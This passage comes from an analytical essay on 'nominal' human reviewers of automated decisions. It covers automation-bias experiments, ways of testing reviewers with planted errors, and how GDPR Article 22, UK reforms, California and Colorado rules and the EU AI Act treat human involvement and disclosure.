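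Another experiment found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes this study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their rate still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

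The participants in these experiments did well on several of Wagner's criteria. Schlicker's participants were not rushed and had complete authority over the answer, and Dratsch's included highly qualified specialists. Wagner's criteria are therefore better at ruling out review than at establishing that it works. A doctor can't review a claim in 1.2 seconds, but may still miss an error when given ten minutes.

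### Who has to show that review works?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, drew a harsher conclusion from earlier evidence of this kind. He surveyed 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, and argued that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because an agency that might have had to defend a faulty or controversial algorithm can point to the human overseer instead, and a junior official gets the blame when something goes wrong. "Strange Loops" raises a similar worry that the appearance of human involvement makes people accept automation they would otherwise oppose.

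Green wants governments to adopt a two-stage process rather than drop human oversight or ban algorithms altogether. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

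Green's process puts the burden of proof in the right place, but approval before adoption is not enough. The AI in Schlicker's study began at 90% accuracy, and an agency that tested it then would have had a good case for using it. The failures came later, and most participants didn't notice them. Green's process would need repeated testing after approval to catch such failures. It also can't guarantee that the public will judge the evidence well, but people who have seen the evidence are at least not being deceived about who decides.

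Price, Crootof and Kaminski (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, share Green's dislike of adding a human as a cure-all. They call it the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists engineers have used since the 1950s to sort tasks into what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into the trap when they see something an algorithm can't do and insert a person to do it, without considering that the combination will have problems of its own. But Price and colleagues emphasise that humans can fill many roles in a system, and they want the law to regulate the system as a whole.

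Their view is a useful corrective to Green's, which mostly concerns quality control. Someone who catches few errors might still be worth having, for instance to listen to an upset claimant or explain a decision. But this only justifies including a human whose actual role is the one people think it is. A patient who sees a medical director's signature on a denial would reasonably take it to mean that a doctor has judged the claim. If the doctor hasn't, it is no defense that the doctor was there for some other purpose.

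Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, want readers to challenge the phrase "human in the loop" wherever it appears. They define humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing, as language that presents a system as favourably as possible without disclosing its possible downsides. They suggest asking whether the human helps train the system or takes part in its decisions and, if the latter, what effect the human has and what the evidence for it is. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of humans and AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better alone and to increase it when the human was. Schlicker's first block fits this pattern, but the later blocks don't, because the AI's advice made humans worse even though they were better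 than the AI when unaided.

Wilson and colleagues say that a human who has no evident effect on decisions is probably there as humanwashing. The suspicion is fair, but a careful reviewer of a very accurate system would also have little visible effect.

### Three hundred denials

A hypothetical example shows what evidence would distinguish the two. Suppose a system denies 300 claims, 15 of them wrongly. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of the wrong denials and never overturns a correct one will overturn about 12. That reviewer agrees with the system 96% of the time, compared with 100% for a reviewer who only signs.

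If 15 of the 300 denials are wrong, overturning none is strong evidence that the reviewer only signs. A careful reviewer with an independent 80% chance of catching each error would miss all 15 about once in 30 billion times. But if only one denial is wrong, the same reviewer will overturn nothing one time in five. A perfect agreement rate therefore proves little unless someone knows the error rate. Wagner's criterion that a reviewer should regularly disagree with the machine has the same weakness, and an employer who enforced it could push reviewers into overturning correct decisions.

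Occasional disagreement doesn't prove good review either. A reviewer who overturned 12 denials at random would have the same 96% agreement rate as the careful reviewer, but would on average correct fewer than one wrong denial and reverse about 11 correct ones.

| Reviewer | Agreement with the machine | Wrong denials corrected, out of 15 | Planted errors caught, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 96% | 12 | 16 |
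| Overturns 12 at random | 96% | 0.6 on average | 0.8 on average |
| Only signs | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows what would happen if the organisation added to the pile another 20 denials it already knew were wrong, such as old claims it had since paid. These planted errors would distinguish the careful reviewer from the other two almost at once. They also help to estimate the number of real errors. If a reviewer catches 80% of the planted errors and correctly overturns 12 real denials, there were probably about 15 wrong denials (12 ÷ 0.8), so about three people are still owed money. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, because a reviewer who catches crude fakes may miss subtler mistakes. An organisation should therefore also have someone thoroughly re-examine a random sample of denials.

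Appeals are a poor substitute for that. Cigna expected patients to appeal 5% of PxDx denials. If wrongly refused patients appealed at the same rate, fewer than one of the 15 errors would come to light on average.

Time records can at least expose the worst cases. Reviewing the 300 denials properly, at ten minutes each, takes 50 hours. A reviewer who signs them all in six minutes, or 1.2 seconds each, can't have read them. Long hours don't prove much, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it or can lack the information that matters. Extra time won't help a reviewer who sees only billing codes when the diagnosis that would justify a test is in the patient's records. Authority needs checking too, because a reviewer may recognise 16 of the 20 planted errors but be unable to overturn them without a manager's permission.

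It also helps to record what the reviewer thought before seeing the machine's answer. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review article, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that a hospital can count how often the AI led a clinician to change a right answer to a wrong one. Judging first did not make Schlicker's participants more accurate, but the researchers could tell from those first judgments that the advice was making them less accurate.

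All this is expensive. Spending ten minutes on each of Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken 50,000 hours, and Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped create PxDx, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors. Where the law allows it, an insurer could instead let the software deny claims, have doctors check a sample properly, and tell patients in the denial letter that no doctor had read their claim, which might lead more of them to appeal.

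## Do laws that require human involvement catch the nominal kind?

Whether a nominal reviewer satisfies a law in Europe or the United States depends largely on how that law treats human involvement. Some laws apply only when no human is really involved, so a company may be able to avoid them by adding one. Others require a capable human, or make the company prove that its human affected the decision. Most of these laws govern actual involvement much more than what the affected party believes about it.

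### Laws that apply only when no human decides

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorizes, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

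Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on the word "solely". If a lender's software rejects loan applicants by itself, the article applies. If an employee has to approve each rejection, it may not. If it doesn't, the lender avoids the restriction and the duty to offer human intervention. It also avoids a separate duty to tell applicants that it makes decisions automatically and to explain the logic involved. An applicant could therefore learn less about the software because an employee approved the rejection.

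The European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, which "Strange Loops" cites in a footnote, warn that an organization can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. A real reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. This test is stricter than the definition in "Strange Loops", under which an official who can only move a file up the queue is still in the loop.

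The guidelines don't bind courts, but two rulings in 2023 took a similar view. The first concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use to decide on loans. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the bank made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also worried that accepting SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in protection, because the bank might not be able to explain the score and the agency would not have to.

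The Court asked whether the score determined the outcome in practice, so it didn't need to decide how well the bank's employees reviewed applications. It treated the earlier, automated scoring as the legal "decision". That approach works best when a separate company supplies the score and refusals follow it closely. It gives less guidance about a reviewer who overrules the software one time in five.

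In the second case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that employees on its risk team had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained how qualified they were, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts. The court caught the nominal involvement, but only after drivers had sued Uber over reviews they could not see.

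In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. The new text would make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. It also keeps the word "solely", so a nominal reviewer would still raise the same problem.

Britain has rewritten its version. Since February 2026, a decision there counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The legislation doesn't define "meaningful" further, but ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't qualify. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticized the new arrangements in September 2026.

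The British reform also gave companies less need to pretend that a human decides. They can now fully automate most significant decisions (the main restrictions are on sensitive data, such as health records), as long as they inform people and let them make their case, get human intervention and contest the result. A company can still avoid those safeguards if it succeeds in passing off a nominal reviewer as the one who decides.

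California's rules on automated decisions, which apply from January 1, 2027, are more specific. They cover technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), human involvement requires a reviewer to understand what the output means and how to use it, examine it along with any other relevant information, and have the power to make or change the decision.

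Cigna's doctors would surely fail the second condition if they spent 1.2 seconds on a claim. The participants in Schlicker's heart-sound experiment might well have passed all three. So the California test, like Wagner's criteria, can exclude reviewers who don't look, but not those who look and miss the errors. A business that passes the test gains a lot, because the rules no longer apply to that decision. If it fails, it must usually let people either opt out of the technology or appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

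### Laws that require a capable overseer

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

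These duties require a human, so a company can't escape them by adding one. Appointing a reviewer with no power would clearly violate Article 26. But it is much easier to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias than to get them to resist it. A training session and a warning on the screen might satisfy an inspector without showing that the overseer catches mistakes. This was Green's main complaint about oversight policies. The Act's strictest oversight rules apply to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Generally, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

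A system on the high-risk list that doesn't profile people can also be exempt from the oversight duties if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. So developers still have some reason to describe the human's part as larger than it is.

The oversight duties are not yet in force. Amendments in 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. California's SB 947 applies sooner, from July 2027, and requires human involvement when employers use automated systems in discipline and dismissal decisions.

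### Colorado's presumption

Colorado requires companies to prove that the person involved in a decision made a difference to it. Its Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, signed in May 2026 and effective January 1, 2027, covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and insurance. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), an output materially influences a decision if it is more than a negligible factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people.

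The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on November 19. Staney (2026) quotes the text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, from his newsletter on recruiting. If a system scores, ranks, classifies or recommends a person, and the employer reviews the result before or during the decision, the law presumes that the result materially influenced the decision.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate, and also looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score while deciding, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the rest of the review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the manager has no such evidence.

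An employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the decision maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the score, and had the necessary time, authority and expertise. Evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output also helps. Neither version in the August notice included the time criterion, which is awkward for employers who bought the software to get through applications faster.

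The tests for a real reviewer have a lot in common, including the one Colorado uses when a rejected person asks for a human review:

| Test | Authority to change the decision | Competence | Information beyond the output | Enough time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Yes | Yes | All relevant data | Not listed |
| California | Yes | Can interpret and use the output | Any other relevant information | Not listed |
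| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Competence and training | Not listed | Not listed |
| Colorado, to rebut the presumption | Yes | Subject expertise | Substantial other information | Yes |
| Colorado, review on request | Yes | Training | Relevant primary evidence | Not listed |

None of the five requires evidence that the reviewer catches errors. Colorado comes closest because it counts a decision that departed from the output, but a reviewer who overturned decisions at random could also point to one.

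In August the department was considering two standards for a negligible factor. Under the first, the output could have only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" impact. Under the second, it could be negligible if other information played a significantly larger role. The department chose the second for its October draft. This helped businesses, but it made it harder to determine whether an output was negligible, because people are poor judges of how much a score swayed them. The first standard's list of rebuttal evidence included an independent judgment that the decision maker had recorded before the output was available. An investigator could check such a record but would struggle to test a manager's recollection that the interview mattered more.

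Business groups wanted more, and the technology trade group CTA asked Colorado to exempt any tool if a human with override authority independently reviews its output. If a glance at the file counted as independent review, Colorado would again be rewarding nominal reviewers.

Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, made a better argument in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The October draft applied the presumption only where the decision was consistent with the output. Crenshaw objected that this confused correlation with causation, because the presumption would also cover a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the tool. Crenshaw argued that the rule would therefore penalize accurate tools and discourage human review.

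Agreement is weak evidence of influence, but a presumption only settles who has to produce the records, and the employer has them. The Chamber also asked the department to delete the consistency condition and use the factors about independent review as the test instead. The adopted wording that Staney quotes keeps the presumption but drops the condition. If that wording is the whole test, the deletion broadened the rule, which now applies even when the employer departs from the score.

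Consumer groups object that the rules are too weak. EPIC, a privacy research center, in October called the proposed rules a positive step, but its counsel Kara Williams testified that many of them would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility". The structure of the law gives companies one way to do this. An employer that believes it can rebut the presumption will conclude that the law doesn't cover its tool, and may send rejected applicants no disclosure. Those applicants then have little reason to complain, and nobody examines the employer's evidence unless the attorney general asks for it.

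If the law covers the tool, a rejected applicant gets a disclosure within 30 days and can ask for a human to review the decision. The employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. AI "may not assist" in the review, which should prevent a company from using software to handle a complaint about software. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology*, the statute requires a trained reviewer who can override the decision, considers the relevant primary evidence, does not default to the system's output, and has enough information to understand the system's purpose and limits.

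Crenshaw told the department that the statute required only training and authority to override, which leaves out the conditions most likely to exclude a nominal reviewer. The right to review also has a large limit, because employers and other companies have to provide it only as far as is "commercially reasonable". Review becomes more expensive as a company automates more decisions, so the companies that rely most on software may have the strongest grounds for not providing it.

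For now the attorney general can't enforce any of this. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's earlier AI law, and the federal government joined the case on xAI's side. In April 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado barred the attorney general from enforcing that law, or any replacement passed in the same session, until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction (*Minute Order*, 2026). The order also bars investigations, and it covers all violations before that date. A company that ignores the rules in January 2027 may therefore never face a penalty, even if xAI loses.

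xAI has 28 days from the "final adoption" of the rules to make its request. Counting from November 19, that would be December 17. But Staney reported on December 3 that the rules were adopted and not yet final, in which case the 28 days may not have started. Even without the court order, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to fix a violation.

### What people must be told

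Article 50 of the AI Act directly addresses the appearance of human involvement. Since August 2026, developers have had to ensure that people who interact with an AI system know it is one, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which the state is implementing alongside its law on automated decisions, similarly requires operators to tell users they are talking to AI, not a human, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*.

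These rules address the problem that "Strange Loops" illustrated with Google Duplex, but not the problem of the powerless clerk. Someone who argues with an official, or who gets a denial letter signed by a doctor, is not interacting with an AI system in the sense of Article 50, however little the human contributed. Article 50 doesn't require anyone to disclose that a reviewer cannot change the result or has never done so. It also doesn't cover faux automation, since it doesn't require anyone to disclose the human behind an apparent machine.

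Under Article 50, publishers must label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The article gives no test for whether the review was real, so a publisher could leave off the label after an editor had only skimmed the text.

Other parts of the AI Act come somewhat closer to catching nominal reviewers. An organization that uses a listed high-risk system to make or assist decisions about people must tell them so. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI system's role in it. An honest answer would sometimes expose a nominal reviewer, but the organization's duty is to describe what the system did. It could truthfully say "The system produced a recommendation, which a member of staff approved"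 whether the review was careful or took a second.

California's rules require a business to give people a notice before using the technology, including a description of the role a human plays. But the rules cover a business only if its human involvement falls short of the three-part test. A business that admits its reviewer is nominal must therefore explain the reviewer's role, while one that wrongly believes its reviewer is adequate will send no notice, even though its customers most need the explanation.

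The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, went further. A company that turned someone down would have to describe the role of any human reviewers as well as the software's. In one of the draft's examples, which does this well, an employer tells a candidate that the automated score counted equally with the scores from employees who interviewed the candidate. In another example, a landlord charging a tenant a higher deposit explains that an automated system produces a score and that an employee reviews the score and the system's inputs.

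The tenant still doesn't know whether that employee can lower the deposit, or has ever done so. A landlord with a nominal reviewer could copy the example and give the tenant the same false hope the driver had at the motor-vehicle office. The draft also prohibited misleading disclosures, so the attorney general could argue that "reviewed by an employee" is deceptive if the employee has no power. A simpler rule would have made the landlord state whether the employee can change the deposit and how often employees do.
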